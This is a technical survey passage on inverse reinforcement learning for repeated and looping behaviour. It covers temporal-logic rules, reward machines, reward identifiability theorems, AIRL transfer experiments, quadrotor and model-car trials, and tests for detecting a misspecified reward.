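Memarian and colleagues (2020) let the learner ask a teacher which sequences of subgoals complete the task. According to Topper and colleagues, their method builds an automaton from the answers and then infers a reward on the product of the automaton and the environment. The learner finds out from the answers when the agent succeeds, information it lacks in ordinary IRL. Memarian and colleagues also showed that when the true reward depends on history, IRL without memory gives poor results and the learner often earns no reward.

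Shah and colleagues (2018) infer rules in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020) summarises their approach. A candidate rule combines conditions that must always hold, events that must eventually happen, and constraints on their order. When the demonstrations satisfy two rules, the stricter one has the higher likelihood, because runs are less likely to satisfy it by accident. The method treats all $2^N$ combinations of satisfied and broken conditions as equally likely, where $N$ is the number of conditions. A run would then satisfy all of them by chance once in $2^N$ cases, so each further condition that the demonstrations meet doubles the rule's likelihood. For the patrol, a rule with four visits and three constraints on their order has seven conditions, so it would have $2^6 = 64$ times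 the likelihood of "visit A" alone.

Repetition is difficult for rules of this kind. One visit is enough to satisfy "eventually visit A", so the rule gives the agent no reason to start a second lap. Linear temporal logic can also express the endless version, "visit A and B infinitely often":

$$\mathbf{GF}\,A \wedge \mathbf{GF}\,B$$

$\mathbf{G}$ means "always" and $\mathbf{F}$ means "eventually", so the formula requires that, at every moment, a visit to A and a visit to B still lie ahead.

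No finite run can verify or refute this rule. A recording of an agent alternating between A and B a thousand times doesn't show whether the agent will alternate forever, which would satisfy the rule, or eventually stay in A for good, which would break it. Similarly, an agent that has never visited A could still start alternating later. By contrast, a single visit to A verifies "eventually visit A", and a single touch of lava refutes "never touch lava".

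A learner that must judge whether a finite recording completes the task needs a rule that such a recording can satisfy, such as "visit A and B at least three times each", and someone has to choose the number. A reward machine for the same task gives a reward for each trip, so every choice in the recording is evidence about the reward, whether or not the agent ever stops. But a machine that returns to its first node also implies that the agent will keep going forever, which no recording can confirm.

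## Whether a demonstration can show which explanation is right

Suppose one reward machine rewards an agent for circling a track forever, and another rewards it for stopping after a thousand laps. A recording of nine hundred laps fits both. Such recordings also fit different kinds of explanation, and researchers often choose between them for convenience. Šošić and colleagues, for example, recommend using subgoals rather than an enlarged state because they require only small changes to the standard model. That is a good reason to use subgoals, but it isn't evidence that the agent has them.

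### Five explanations of the same laps

Picture a robot in a square corridor whose corners, in clockwise order, are A, B, C and D. At each step it can drive to the next corner in the direction it faces, stay where it is, or turn round. A recording starts at A and shows the robot driving clockwise for many laps without a mistake. At least five explanations fit:

- An action-based reward gives the robot 1 whenever it chooses to drive clockwise.
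- The robot has a battery, which belongs in the state. It recharges at A and works at C, where a full battery earns 1 and is then empty. Turning round takes a step, so the quickest way to the next stop is always straight on.
- Each corner has a subgoal, which is the next corner clockwise.
- The robot has a hidden goal, which switches to the next corner whenever the robot arrives.
- A reward machine gives 1 for each corner reached in the order A, B, C, D, and its node records which corner comes next.

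Under all five explanations, driving on is the only best action at every recorded step. In the softmax choice model, larger rewards make mistakes rarer, so with large enough rewards each explanation gives the recording a probability arbitrarily close to 1. Flawless laps therefore cannot distinguish between any two of the explanations, however many laps are recorded.

The explanations do disagree about what the robot would do if someone interfered.

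| Explanation | Restarted at C facing B, battery empty | Corner B blocked | Battery kept full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-based reward | Turns round, then drives clockwise | Keeps trying to drive from A into B | No change |
| Battery in the state | Drives through B to A and carries on anticlockwise | Goes back and forth between A and C through D | Stays at C |
| Subgoal for each corner | Turns round, then drives clockwise | Acts at random at A, and returns there if it drifts away | No change |
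| Switching rewards | Drives to its starting goal, which the model has to guess, then follows the order | Wanders at random once its goal is B | No change |
| Reward machine | Drives through B to A, turns round, then drives clockwise | Wanders at random once it needs B | No change |

In the first column, the experimenter restarts the robot before setting it down, so it has no memory of earlier laps. Under the definition Shehab and colleagues use, a reward machine always starts in the same node, here the one where A is the next goal. A switching model instead gives each goal a probability of being the starting one.

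The robot acts randomly in the middle column because it has no reachable goal, so all its actions are equally good. Small details of an explanation can change the predicted behaviour. If the action-based reward were for completing a clockwise move rather than choosing one, the robot would go back and forth between A and C, as the battery explanation predicts (at least with $\gamma = 0.9$).

Mistakes in a demonstration can help show which explanation is right, because the explanations predict different behaviour afterwards. Suppose the robot is at A with a full battery, but turns round by mistake and drives to D. With an action-based reward or subgoals, it turns round again at once. With the battery explanation, it drives on to C, which is now the nearest place with a reward, and keeps going anticlockwise. With switching rewards or the reward machine, the next reward is still at B, so the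 robot drives there through C and then turns round.

Two pairs of explanations are harder to separate. If the subgoal reward is $1/\gamma$ times the reward for driving clockwise, the action-based reward and the subgoals give every action the same softmax probability at every corner, whichever way the robot faces. No recording in the intact corridor can then separate them, no matter how long it is or how many mistakes it contains. Switching rewards and the reward machine always give the same best action in this corridor, but they give mistakes different probabilities. A very long recording with many mistakes could separate them in principle, if the softmax model describes the mistakes exactly.

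### Three laps or for ever

Now suppose a recording shows three laps and ends. Did the robot intend exactly three laps, or would it have gone on for ever? Both explanations predict the recorded actions equally well, so the only remaining evidence is that the recording ended when it did. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{exactly three}\mid\text{recording})}{P(\text{for ever}\mid\text{recording})} = \frac{P(\text{exactly three})}{P(\text{for ever})}\times\frac{P(\text{three laps recorded}\mid\text{exactly three})}{P(\text{three laps recorded}\mid\text{for ever})}$$

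The last fraction depends on how the recorder works.

| How the recording ends | Probability if exactly three | Probability if for ever | Shift towards "exactly three" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A finite task is always recorded to its end; an endless one is cut off after one to ten laps, all equally likely | 1 | 1/10 | 10 to 1 |
| At a limit of one to ten laps, all equally likely, or when the robot stops, whichever comes first | 8/10 | 1/10 | 8 to 1 |
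| After three laps, as set in advance | 1 | 1 | none |
| After the time needed for one to ten laps, all equally likely, whether or not the robot is still moving | 1/10 | 1/10 | none |

Under the last rule, the recording happened to end just before it would have shown a fourth lap or a motionless robot, either of which would have settled the question.

Even the shift of 10 to 1 towards "exactly three" is weaker evidence than it looks, because "exactly three" is one of many possible counts and stands out only after someone has seen three laps. Suppose the learner gives "for ever" a prior probability of 1/2 and divides the other half equally among the counts from one to ten. "Exactly three" then starts at 1/20, and the shift makes it only as probable as "for ever". The recording rules out the other nine counts, but the probability that the robot would ever stop is still 1/2.

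A second recording of three laps, made under the same rule, would raise the odds to 10 to 1, and a third would raise them to 100 to 1. If someone always sets the recorder to three laps, more recordings will not help show which explanation is right.

The usual Bayesian IRL calculation multiplies the probabilities of the observed actions and treats the length of each recording as fixed in advance. It therefore does not use the endpoint as evidence about the reward. An analyst who knows how the recordings ended has to add that knowledge separately.

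### What unlimited behaviour would reveal

Identifiability theory asks which rewards would remain possible if the learner had unlimited data. Cao and colleagues give a complete answer for an agent that receives a bonus for randomness with weight $\lambda$. Let $\pi(a \mid s)$ be its observed action probabilities. For any list of state values $v(s)$ whatsoever, exactly one action-based reward produces both that behaviour and those values:

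$$R(s,a) = \lambda\log\pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,v(s')$$

So the behaviour leaves one free number per state. On the four-state ring with $\gamma = 0.9$, for example, raising $v(1)$ by 10 adds 10 to the reward for every action taken in state 1 and subtracts 9 from the reward for every action that leads there. The agent loses 9 on entering state 1 and gains 10 on its next action. Discounted by one step, that 10 is worth 9, so the two changes cancel and the agent has no reason to change its behaviour. Researchers call such a change *potential shaping*.

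*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) also states that behaviour alone determines a reward only up to a potential of this kind. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, and adds that rewards for things the agent never does are also undetermined. This addition matters a lot for loops, because a flawless recording of the ring contains only four of the twelve state-action pairs and gives the learner no direct evidence about how the agent would choose between the other eight.

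Cao and colleagues prove that if the learner sees agents with the same reward in two sufficiently different environments, or with different discount factors, at most one reward fits both, apart from an added constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the environments are not different enough to identify the reward if one potential in the first and another in the second change the reward in exactly the same way.

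On the ring, changing the discount factor is enough. Let $w$ and $\tilde w$ be potentials that change the reward in the same way under $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\gamma = 0.5$. Staying put requires $0.1\,w(s) = 0.5\,\tilde w(s)$, so $\tilde w = w/5$. Stepping clockwise requires

$$w(s) - 0.9\,w(s+1) = \tfrac15 w(s) - 0.1\,w(s+1)$$

which simplifies to $w(s) = w(s+1)$. The potential is the same in every state, so it changes the reward only by a constant.

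Blocking one state is not enough to identify the whole reward. If the agent can no longer enter state 2, comparing its choices before and after the change shows that states 1, 2 and 3 must have the same potential, because moves into state 2 from neighbouring states now fail. The potential of state 4 can still take any value, since every move into or out of it works as before. The learner would also have to block state 4 or change something else.

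These theorems assume that the analyst has described the state correctly. They can be used to find the right reward within one kind of explanation, but not to choose between an action-based reward and a battery. They can still reveal a mistake, because if no single reward explains the behavior in both environments, some assumption is wrong.

### Periodic environments

In *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) study tasks with a fixed number of decisions and a reward that does not change with time. When the outcome of every move is certain and the start is fixed, how often a maximum-entropy agent takes each path determines that path's total reward, up to a constant shared by all paths. Kim and colleagues call this weak identifiability.

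Strong identifiability means the learner can also find the reward for each state-action pair, again up to a constant. This is like working out the price of every item in a shop from customers' total bills, which is possible only if customers buy different enough combinations.

Their condition concerns a graph with a node for each state-action pair and an arrow wherever one pair can follow another. The graph is *aperiodic* if no whole number above 1 divides the length of every cycle. If the agent can get from any pair to any other and the model is weakly identifiable, then strong identifiability is possible for long enough tasks exactly when the graph is aperiodic.

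The ring without the option of staying put fails this test, because every route back to the start has an even number of steps. Cao and colleagues show how this hides part of the reward. Add $c$ to all rewards in states 1 and 3, and subtract $c/\gamma$ from all rewards in states 2 and 4. The agent alternates between these groups whatever it does, so the change at one step cancels the change at the next:

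$$\gamma^t c - \gamma^{t+1}\frac{c}{\gamma} = 0$$

If one change is left over at the end, it is the same for every path of the same length from the same starting point, so it does not affect the agent's choices.

Letting the agent stay put adds a cycle of length 1, which makes the graph aperiodic. A version of the theorem by Cao and colleagues then needs only three decisions on the ring, if the learner knows the exact action probabilities at each stage and any reward for finishing. So the option of staying, which prevents a reward on states from explaining a loop, also makes rewards easier to identify. Kim and colleagues recommend that neuroscientists who study mice in mazes use mazes that let the mouse remain still.

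Periodicity in these theorems is a property of the environment, not of the behaviour. If an agent usually circles in an aperiodic environment, its reward is still identifiable as long as it sometimes does other things. The known deadline also matters because at the last decision the agent has no future to consider apart from any reward for finishing, so its choice depends directly on the immediate rewards. At earlier decisions it weighs immediate rewards against future ones, and comparing the stages separates the two. A learner therefore needs many recordings of the task with known endings rather than a single endless recording of laps.

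Randomness in the environment can also hide a reward. Kim and colleagues give the example of an agent that moves to a random state whatever it does. Even if one state gave 10 more reward than the others, the agent would behave as if they all gave the same reward.

### Reward machines that produce the same behaviour

Behaviour can identify a reward machine at best up to policy-equivalence, since two policy-equivalent machines lead to the same behaviour after every history that can occur in the environment. Shehab and colleagues point out that machines that always give the same rewards for the same labels are policy-equivalent. Policy-equivalent machines can also give different rewards, since potential shaping can change the rewards without changing the behaviour. For machines with a single node, policy-equivalence is the same as the ordinary equivalence between rewards.

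The environment matters because it limits which histories can occur. In the square corridor the robot cannot go from A to C without passing B or D, so its behaviour there cannot show how its machine would respond to reading A and then C. Two machines that differ only in that response are policy-equivalent in the corridor, but they may not be in an open room.

A machine for exactly three laps and one for endless laps are not policy-equivalent, because they lead to different behaviour after the third lap. Shehab and colleagues' bound guarantees that a learner can detect such a difference from histories of $|S|\,u_{\max}^2$ labels, where $u_{\max}$ is the analyst's limit on the number of nodes. On the ring, the machine for three laps and a stop has 13 nodes, so a limit of 13 gives a bound of $4 \times 13^2 = 676$ labels. But that limit also rules out "stop after a thousand laps" before the learner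 sees any data. Without a limit, no finite history would be enough, since the agent could always be counting to a higher number.

Recording the agent for 676 steps, the required depth, would also not be enough. The theorem needs the agent's action probabilities after *every* possible history up to that length, and the recording contains only one history of each length. With three actions at each step, the ring has $3^6 = 729$ possible six-step paths from a given start, and a flawless demonstrator follows only one of them.

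The agent that receives a reward for clockwise steps takes them with probability 0.787. A particular path of six steps with two particular mistakes has probability $0.787^4 \times 0.107^2 \approx 0.004$, so it occurs in about one run in 230. Estimating how the agent behaves after that path, with a standard error of about five percentage points, takes around 100 examples of it, and so about 23,000 runs. Using shorter histories, as Shehab and colleagues did in their experiments, greatly reduces the number of paths. It doesn't help if the demonstrator never makes mistakes, because the informative paths then never occur.

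### One hidden reward across many tasks

Changing the task reveals new choices more efficiently than waiting for mistakes. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) consider a person who performs a series of tasks with the same hidden reward $\theta(s)$, such as a reward for courtesy towards other drivers. Each task $t$ adds a known reward $R_t(s)$, such as a reward for parking the car, and the person maximises $\theta + R_t$. Amin and colleagues prove that two hidden rewards lead to the same optimal behaviour in all possible tasks only if they differ by a constant.

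If the learner can design the tasks, it can find $\theta$ by binary search. In every state the person can stay or go to a reference state worth 0. Suppose one state has a hidden reward of 0.3, and the learner knows only that it is between $-1$ and 1.

| Reward added by the task | Total for staying | Person's choice | What the learner knows about the hidden reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | stays | between 0 and 1 |
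| $-0.5$ | $-0.2$ | leaves | between 0 and 0.5 |
| $-0.25$ | 0.05 | stays | between 0.25 and 0.5 |
| $-0.375$ | $-0.075$ | leaves | between 0.25 and 0.375 |

Seven tasks are enough to find the reward to within 0.01. One demonstration covers all the states, so the number of tasks needed does not depend on the number of states.

Usually the learner has to take the tasks as they come. In this version it proposes a policy for each task, and the person demonstrates the right one only if the proposal loses more than $\varepsilon$. The learner keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere containing all the hidden rewards that are still possible, and acts as if the one at its centre were true. Each mistake rules out at least half of the ellipsoid, and the learner draws the smallest new ellipsoid around what remains. With $d$ unknown numbers, the total number of mistakes is at most

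$$2d(d+1)\log\frac{4\sqrt d}{\varepsilon}$$

For the ring, $d = 3$ when one state's reward is fixed at 0. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the learner makes at most 101 mistakes, however many tasks follow. Amin and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better on the hardest sequences of tasks, where the number of mistakes grows at least in proportion to $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

A learner can make few mistakes and still know little about the reward. If the same task comes up every day, the learner can copy the first demonstration and never make another mistake, but it never learns anything more about $\theta$. Repeated laps are an extreme case. In a fixed environment where the learner can choose only the added rewards, how accurately it can infer $\theta$ depends on how much the available policies differ in the states they visit. If they all visit the same states equally often, no added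 reward will reveal anything about $\theta$.

Amin and colleagues assume a state-based reward, so their method cannot represent a preference for clockwise steps, but changing the task would expose the error. Suppose an agent on the ring gets 1 for each clockwise step, and someone adds a reward of 0.5 in state 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the agent still does best by circling. Under a state-based reward, circling is optimal only if the total reward is the same in every state. The learner would therefore infer from the original laps that the hidden reward is constant, and from the new laps that it is 0.5 lower in state 1 than elsewhere. No state-based reward satisfies both conditions. More laps of the original task would only have made the constant reward look more probable.

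This test requires the added reward. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), an earlier paper in the same line of work, notes that no single experiment can rule out a constant reward when the agent has no other reward.

Later work has improved the guarantees for a closely related problem, online inverse linear optimisation. In each round, an agent uses a hidden list of $d$ weights to choose the best option from a set that can change between rounds, and the learner tries to predict a choice that is just as good. The learner's *regret* is the total value lost through its predictions. *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (Sakaue and colleagues, 2025) gives an efficient method whose regret grows only with $d$ times the logarithm of the number of rounds, and a version that allows for an agent whose choices are not always optimal. *Efficient Online Inverse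 Optimization with O(d) Regret* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) removes the logarithm, so regret stays below a fixed multiple of $d$ however many rounds there are. These bounds still cover only predictions in the tasks that occur. If nothing changes between rounds, the learner can easily meet them while the weights remain undetermined.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

Varied tasks are most useful when the remaining explanations predict different behaviour in them. Shehab and colleagues apply this principle in their active method for reward machines, which queries histories on which the candidate machines differ. For the robot in the square corridor, at most three interventions, each repeated several times to allow for mistakes, would distinguish all five explanations.

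The experimenter should first keep the battery full. If the robot stops at C and stays there, the battery explains its laps. If it keeps circling, the experimenter should wait until it has left A for B, then lift it and set it down at D, facing C, without restarting it. A robot with an action-based reward or subgoals will turn round at once, whereas one that remembers its next corner will drive through C to B.

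If the robot turns round at once, blocking B will show which of the two remaining explanations is right. The robot will keep trying to enter B if its reward is action-based, and will act at random at A if it has subgoals.

If it drives to B, the remaining explanations are switching rewards and a reward machine, which differ in whether the robot plans beyond its current goal. Suppose the experimenter changes the robot's speed so that each side of the corridor takes two steps and turning round takes three. While the robot is heading for B, the experimenter sets it down at C facing D, again without restarting it. If it turns back, it reaches B in five steps, but then has to turn again and reaches C in ten. If it drives on, it reaches B in six steps and C in eight. A robot with switching rewards considers only B, so it turns back. With the reward machine and $\gamma = 0.9$, driving on is worth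 about 15% more, so the robot drives on.

A similar experiment could test whether SWIRL's location-dependent switching or a single thirst-dependent reward better explains the mice's trips to the water port in the labyrinth. An experimenter could let some of the mice drink their fill before they enter. If thirst drives the trips, these mice should rarely visit the port at first and go more often as they become thirsty again. If location alone triggers the switches, they should visit as often as usual from the start. The experimenter would have to test both models without refitting them, because a switching model fitted to the new recordings could learn that these mice seldom switch to water.

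## Whether the inferred reward works outside the demonstration

Researchers usually infer a reward instead of copying behaviour because a reward can still apply when conditions change. In his thesis, Michini describes a reward as invariant to changes in the environment's dynamics (its transition probabilities), but this is true only of some rewards. A reward for pressing a particular button just restates the policy of pressing it, so it fails under the same changes as that policy.

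### Rewards that survive every change of dynamics

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call an inferred reward *disentangled* if it leads to the same optimal policy as the agent's true reward under all the dynamics in question. They assume that the true reward depends only on the state and that the agent receives a bonus for randomness. They then prove two theorems:

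- If a state-based reward reproduces the agent's behaviour in one suitable environment, it is disentangled for all dynamics.
- If an inferred reward is disentangled for all dynamics, it must be state-based.

An environment is suitable if every pair of its states is linked, either directly or through a chain of other states. Two states are directly linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state. The ring is suitable if the agent has the option of staying put. Without that option, no chain links an odd state to an even one, so the ring is not suitable.

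The proof of the first theorem starts from the fact that two rewards produce the same policy only if their Q-values differ by some function $f(s)$ of the state. Writing $r$ for the true reward and $r'$ for the inferred one, this gives

$$r'(s) = r(s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[f(s')] - f(s)$$

Neither reward depends on the action, so the expected value of $f$ at the next state must be the same whatever the agent does. If moves always succeed, all the states within one step of $s$ have the same $f$. The links then make $f$ constant everywhere, and $r'$ differs from $r$ only by a constant.

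Fu and colleagues also state the theorem for random moves, but the argument can fail in that case. Kim and colleagues give a counterexample in which the agent moves to a random state whatever it does. The environment links every pair of states, but a reward that is equal in every state produces the same behaviour as one that is much larger in a single state.

For the second theorem, Fu and colleagues use a small loop. From state S, action $a$ leads to A and action $b$ leads to B, and both A and B lead back to S. The true reward is 1 in A and $-1$ in B, so the agent keeps going to A and back. A reward of 1 for taking $a$ and $-1$ for taking $b$ would explain the same behaviour. If someone swaps the effects of the two actions, an agent with this second reward keeps taking $a$, which now leads to B every time.

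A state-based reward can explain that loop because the agent can't stay in A. On the ring it can stay, so by the earlier proof no state-based reward makes circling better than every alternative. A learner restricted to state-based rewards will therefore infer a flat reward from a long recording of laps. A flat reward makes every behaviour equally good under any dynamics, so it transfers perfectly but is useless for choosing between behaviours.

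The second theorem also gives no reason to think that agents have state-based rewards. If an agent's true reward is for clockwise steps, an inferred reward for clockwise steps is trivially disentangled because it is the same reward.

### The transfer experiments

The method that Fu and colleagues tested, adversarial IRL (AIRL), trains a policy and a classifier against each other. The classifier learns to tell the policy's behaviour from the expert's, and the policy changes to fool it. Inside the classifier is the function

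$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

where $g$ is the reward to keep and $h$ absorbs any potential shaping.

On random MDPs with 16 states and four actions, AIRL recovered the true reward when $g$ depended only on the state. When $g$ could also depend on the action, AIRL recovered each action's advantage, which is its Q-value minus the value of the state. After the transition probabilities changed, that reward led to a policy only slightly better than random.

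In a maze, the agent learned to go round a wall on the left. The researchers then moved the wall so that the agent had to go round it on the right. With the state-based reward, the agent scored $-8.82$ on average, close to the $-8.45$ of an agent trained on the true reward. It scored $-31.2$ with the action-based reward and $-29.9$ with a copied policy. Both kept the agent on the old path, which the wall now blocked.

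In the last transfer test, the researchers shrank and disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged "ant" that had learned to run. The state-based reward led to a new crawling gait with a score of 130, compared with 316 for the true reward and $-59$ for a copied policy.

A gait is also a loop of leg movements. A reward that depends only on states can produce one if the state includes the ant's speed, because the ant can't keep moving forward while holding its legs still. But on a running task with no change of dynamics, AIRL scored lower with a state-based reward (892) than with an action-based one (1,840).

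Later methods relaxed the restriction. *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) presents a reward on states and actions as transferable, and *oIRL* (2020) extends AIRL to learn disentangled rewards with a policy over options. These methods are consistent with Fu and colleagues' theorem, which concerns transfer to all possible dynamics, not just the particular changes in an experiment.

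### Swapping the motors

Suppose a robot on the ring infers a reward from a recording of clockwise laps. Someone then swaps its two motors, so the command "clockwise" moves it anticlockwise and vice versa. The robot's model of its motion accounts for the swap, and it computes the best policy for the inferred reward.

| What the learner took from the laps | What the robot does after the swap |
|---|---|
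| A copied policy | Circles anticlockwise |
| 1 for each "clockwise" command | Circles anticlockwise |
| 1 for each move to the next state clockwise | Circles clockwise |
| A reward machine for reaching states 1, 2, 3 and 4 in order | Circles clockwise |
| Four subgoals in the demonstrated order | Circles clockwise |
| Four subgoals without their order | Has no preferred direction |
| A flat reward on states | Has no preference at all |

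With the reward for commands, the robot still earns 1 at every step, so its score does not show that anything is wrong. The subgoals still apply after the swap because they are places, but on the ring only their order determines the direction of travel. A list of waypoints keeps that order, as does Šošić and colleagues' spatial model, which assigns each state the next one as its subgoal.

The command and the move always went together before the swap, so no recording from then could have shown which one the demonstrator valued. The third row isn't necessarily right. For example, someone pedalling an exercise bike doesn't care which way the wheel turns, and would keep pedalling forwards even if that turned the wheel backwards.

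Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version of this problem for rewards that can depend on the state, the action and the next state. The standard choice models, including the softmax, depend only on the expected reward of each action, so a learner can change the rewards for different next states freely as long as their average under the original dynamics stays the same. If the dynamics then change in even one state, the inferred reward may lead to different optimal policies from the true one. However small the change, the error can be as large as 1, the maximum on Skalse and Abate's scale of distance between rewards.

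The ring shows how a tiny change can matter so much. Suppose the clockwise command never failed during the recording. The reward for giving the command and not moving could then be anything, say $-1{,}000$, without affecting the fit. If the motor wears and 1% of commands fail, the expected reward for a clockwise command falls from 1 to

$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times (-1000) = -9.01$$

and the robot stops giving it. A sensible learner would not choose $-1{,}000$ for something it had never seen, but that is thanks to its prior, since the recording doesn't exclude the number.

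An inferred reward can also fail when the discount factor changes. The potential shaping from the identifiability example adds 10 to the reward for every action in state 1 and subtracts 9 from the reward for every action that leads there. If this shaping is applied to the reward of 1 for each clockwise step, the robot still circles with $\gamma = 0.9$. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the 10 is discounted to 5 when the robot enters state 1, which is too little to offset the 9. The robot then avoids entering state 1 and shuttles between states 3 and 4, whereas it would keep circling with the unshaped reward.

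These results are compatible with the first theorem from Fu and colleagues, because making the reward depend only on the state removes the freedom that causes the failures. Whether the inferred reward transfers therefore depends heavily on the class of rewards the learner considers.

### Putting the memory into the state

If the state includes memory, a state-based reward can also explain the loop. The earlier reward for reaching the next place on the ring, which gives 1 when $s = m+1$, depends only on the current position $s$ and the last place reached in order, $m$.

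Fu and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply directly to these pairs. The current pair determines the next memory whatever the agent does, so no pair can lead in one step to two pairs with different memories. Pairs with different memories are therefore never linked, and the function $f$ in the proof can have a different value for each memory.

This is harmless if the memory's update rule and the discount factor stay the same. The next value of $f$ depends only on the current pair, so the extra term $\gamma f(s',m') - f(s,m)$ is still potential shaping after any change to the motors and can't alter the best policy. An inferred reward on the pairs thus leads to the right circuit when the motors are swapped or weak, provided that moves always succeeded in the original environment and the analyst chose the right memory.

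The reward machine achieves the same thing with labels. It rewards the robot for reaching the rooms in order, so new motors or a new floor plan change how the robot gets there but not what it is rewarded for. Someone has to label the new floor plan, though.

### Hand-held flights and a model car

Michini tested subgoals on physical machines, including in one trial with a large change of dynamics. A person moved a quadrotor helicopter through the air by hand with its motors off, while cameras recorded its position and velocity 20 times a second. BNIRL found four subgoals, one at each corner of the path. An autonomous quadrotor then flew to them in order.

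In another trial the person turned the quadrotor through a flip. BNIRL took about three seconds to find two subgoals, one at the bottom of the path and one at the top, where the quadrotor was upside down. The autonomous quadrotor then performed the flip in flight.

A person can move a quadrotor by hand in ways that its rotors can't, so the quadrotor might not have been able to copy the recorded motion. The subgoals transferred because they didn't specify how to get from one to the next, and an existing flight controller determined that. Michini reports that the flights closely matched the hand-held paths, but he supports this with overlaid plots and gives no measure of error. He doesn't report a flight based on the recording in which the quadrotor was moved between corners in random order.

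The car trials used the continuous-state version of the method. A person drove a remote-controlled car for 30 seconds, and the algorithm found six subgoals, which Michini labelled stopping, driving straight, turning left, turning right, drifting left, and drifting right. Ten more 30-second recordings of the same manoeuvres did not raise the number of subgoals much above six.

The car then performed the manoeuvres by itself. Michini compares three of the six with the demonstration and again reports a close match, based on plots. The car and its dynamics were unchanged, so the trial shows that the subgoals were good enough to reproduce the driving, but it doesn't test transfer.

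The car's state consisted of its velocity in two directions, its rate of turning and its wheel speed, with no position. A car that stays in the state "turning left" drives in a circle. Choosing different state variables can therefore turn a loop on the floor into a single point in state space, which a state-based reward can explain.

Maske, Kieson and colleagues object in *Can Co-robots Learn to Teach?* (2016) that the quadrotor demonstration was a "very basic maneuver" between four waypoints. They used sequences of subgoals to teach people to load a truck with a scale-model excavator, varying its starting configuration. In an experiment with 113 participants, instructions based on this approach significantly improved completion time, safety and retention. But people can fill gaps in instructions, so this is weaker evidence about what a robot could do with the subgoals alone.

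### Maximising the wrong kind of reward

A reward from the wrong class may do little damage when a researcher uses it only to describe a recording, but it does damage when a machine maximises it. Suppose a guard circles the ring but pauses for one step in state 1 on every lap. The best-fitting state-based reward gives state 1 the highest value and makes each lap about 1.3 times as probable as a flat reward does. Over 40 laps, it makes the recording more than 30,000 times as probable. A robot that starts in state 1 and maximises this reward stays there forever, leaving the other three corners unguarded.

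On the figure of eight, the best Markovian reward makes the two loops equally good. A robot that maximises it can take the left loop every time without losing any reward. If the demonstrator was making deliveries on both sides, a robot that did this would never deliver to the customers on the right.

An action-based reward can also fail in the opposite direction. Steinhardt and Evans, in a 2017 post about learning human values through IRL, describe someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve a goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly, but it also predicts that the person will continue the task even when a shortcut to the goal appears. Similarly, a driver may circle a block many times while waiting for a passenger. A reward for circling predicts nearly every turn, but a car that maximises it will drive past an empty parking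 space.

Skalse and Abate work out which errors in the choice model are harmless. A learner that assumes a softmax still infers a reward with the right optimal policies if the demonstrator takes every action occasionally and the best actions most often. But if the reward must rank all policies correctly, the only harmless error is a wrong value of $\alpha$. For a learner that assumes a perfect demonstrator, no error in the choice model is harmless. A wrong transition model or discount factor removes these guarantees for all the standard choice models.

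These guarantees apply only to demonstrators with stationary policies, so they don't cover an alternating agent. The summary post *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that IRL typically assumes stationary policies.

Skalse and Abate also prove that under every continuous choice model, including the softmax, small errors in the observed policy can produce very large errors in the inferred reward. This is because nearly flat rewards lead to nearly random behaviour, whatever their shape.

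Suppose one reward function gives 0.01 in state 1 of the ring and another gives 0.01 in state 3, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 2$. Under either function, every action has a probability within 0.006 of one third, so telling them apart would take thousands of observations. But a robot that maximises the first parks in state 1, while one that maximises the second parks in state 3, on the opposite side of the ring. Long recordings of laps push a state-based learner towards rewards like these, so a few stumbles in the recording may determine where the robot parks.

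### Detecting a misfit

An analyst can often notice that a reward doesn't fit and try another class, but this depends on how the fit is checked. Accuracy on single actions is a poor check, as the example of the 99 boring days shows. Steinhardt and Evans warn that a model with the right goal can even score worse than one with the wrong goal if some other detail is slightly off. Visit frequencies are no better, since a flat reward on the ring matches them perfectly.

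A high estimate of the demonstrator's noise is a more useful warning. If the estimate is high but the behaviour is orderly, the reward class or the choice model is probably wrong. In another example from Steinhardt and Evans, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last. After six days, a model in which she is rational apart from softmax noise gives a very high probability that she doesn't care about the task. When she finishes it, the model fits the whole sequence with a high level of noise. A model that includes a human tendency to overweight the present never gives a high probability that she doesn't care.

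For repeated tasks, the analyst can test this by comparing the inferred reward's predictions with those of a table that counts the agent's past actions in each state. Suppose every count starts at one and rises by one each time the agent takes that action. After ten flawless laps of the ring, the table gives a flawless eleventh lap a probability of $(11/13)^4 \approx 0.51$, while a flat reward gives it $1/81 \approx 0.01$. Since the table uses no reward, a reward that predicts so much worse fails to capture some regularity in the behaviour.

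The table must include whatever the analyst suspects is missing. On the figure of eight, a table indexed only by the current state does no better at the crossing than a coin toss. A table that also records the last loop quickly makes the problem clear, because an agent tossing a coin would alternate perfectly through 20 choices only about once in 524,000 attempts.

These comparisons can't detect a reward that fits the recording but fails elsewhere, such as the reward for clockwise commands. To detect one, the analyst has to fit the reward, write down what it predicts after a specific change to the environment, such as swapping the motors, and then watch the demonstrator in the changed environment without refitting. If the demonstrator reverses the commands to keep going clockwise, the reward for commands is wrong. The change should be similar to the conditions in which the machine will have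 to work, because a reward that predicts correctly after one change may fail after another.

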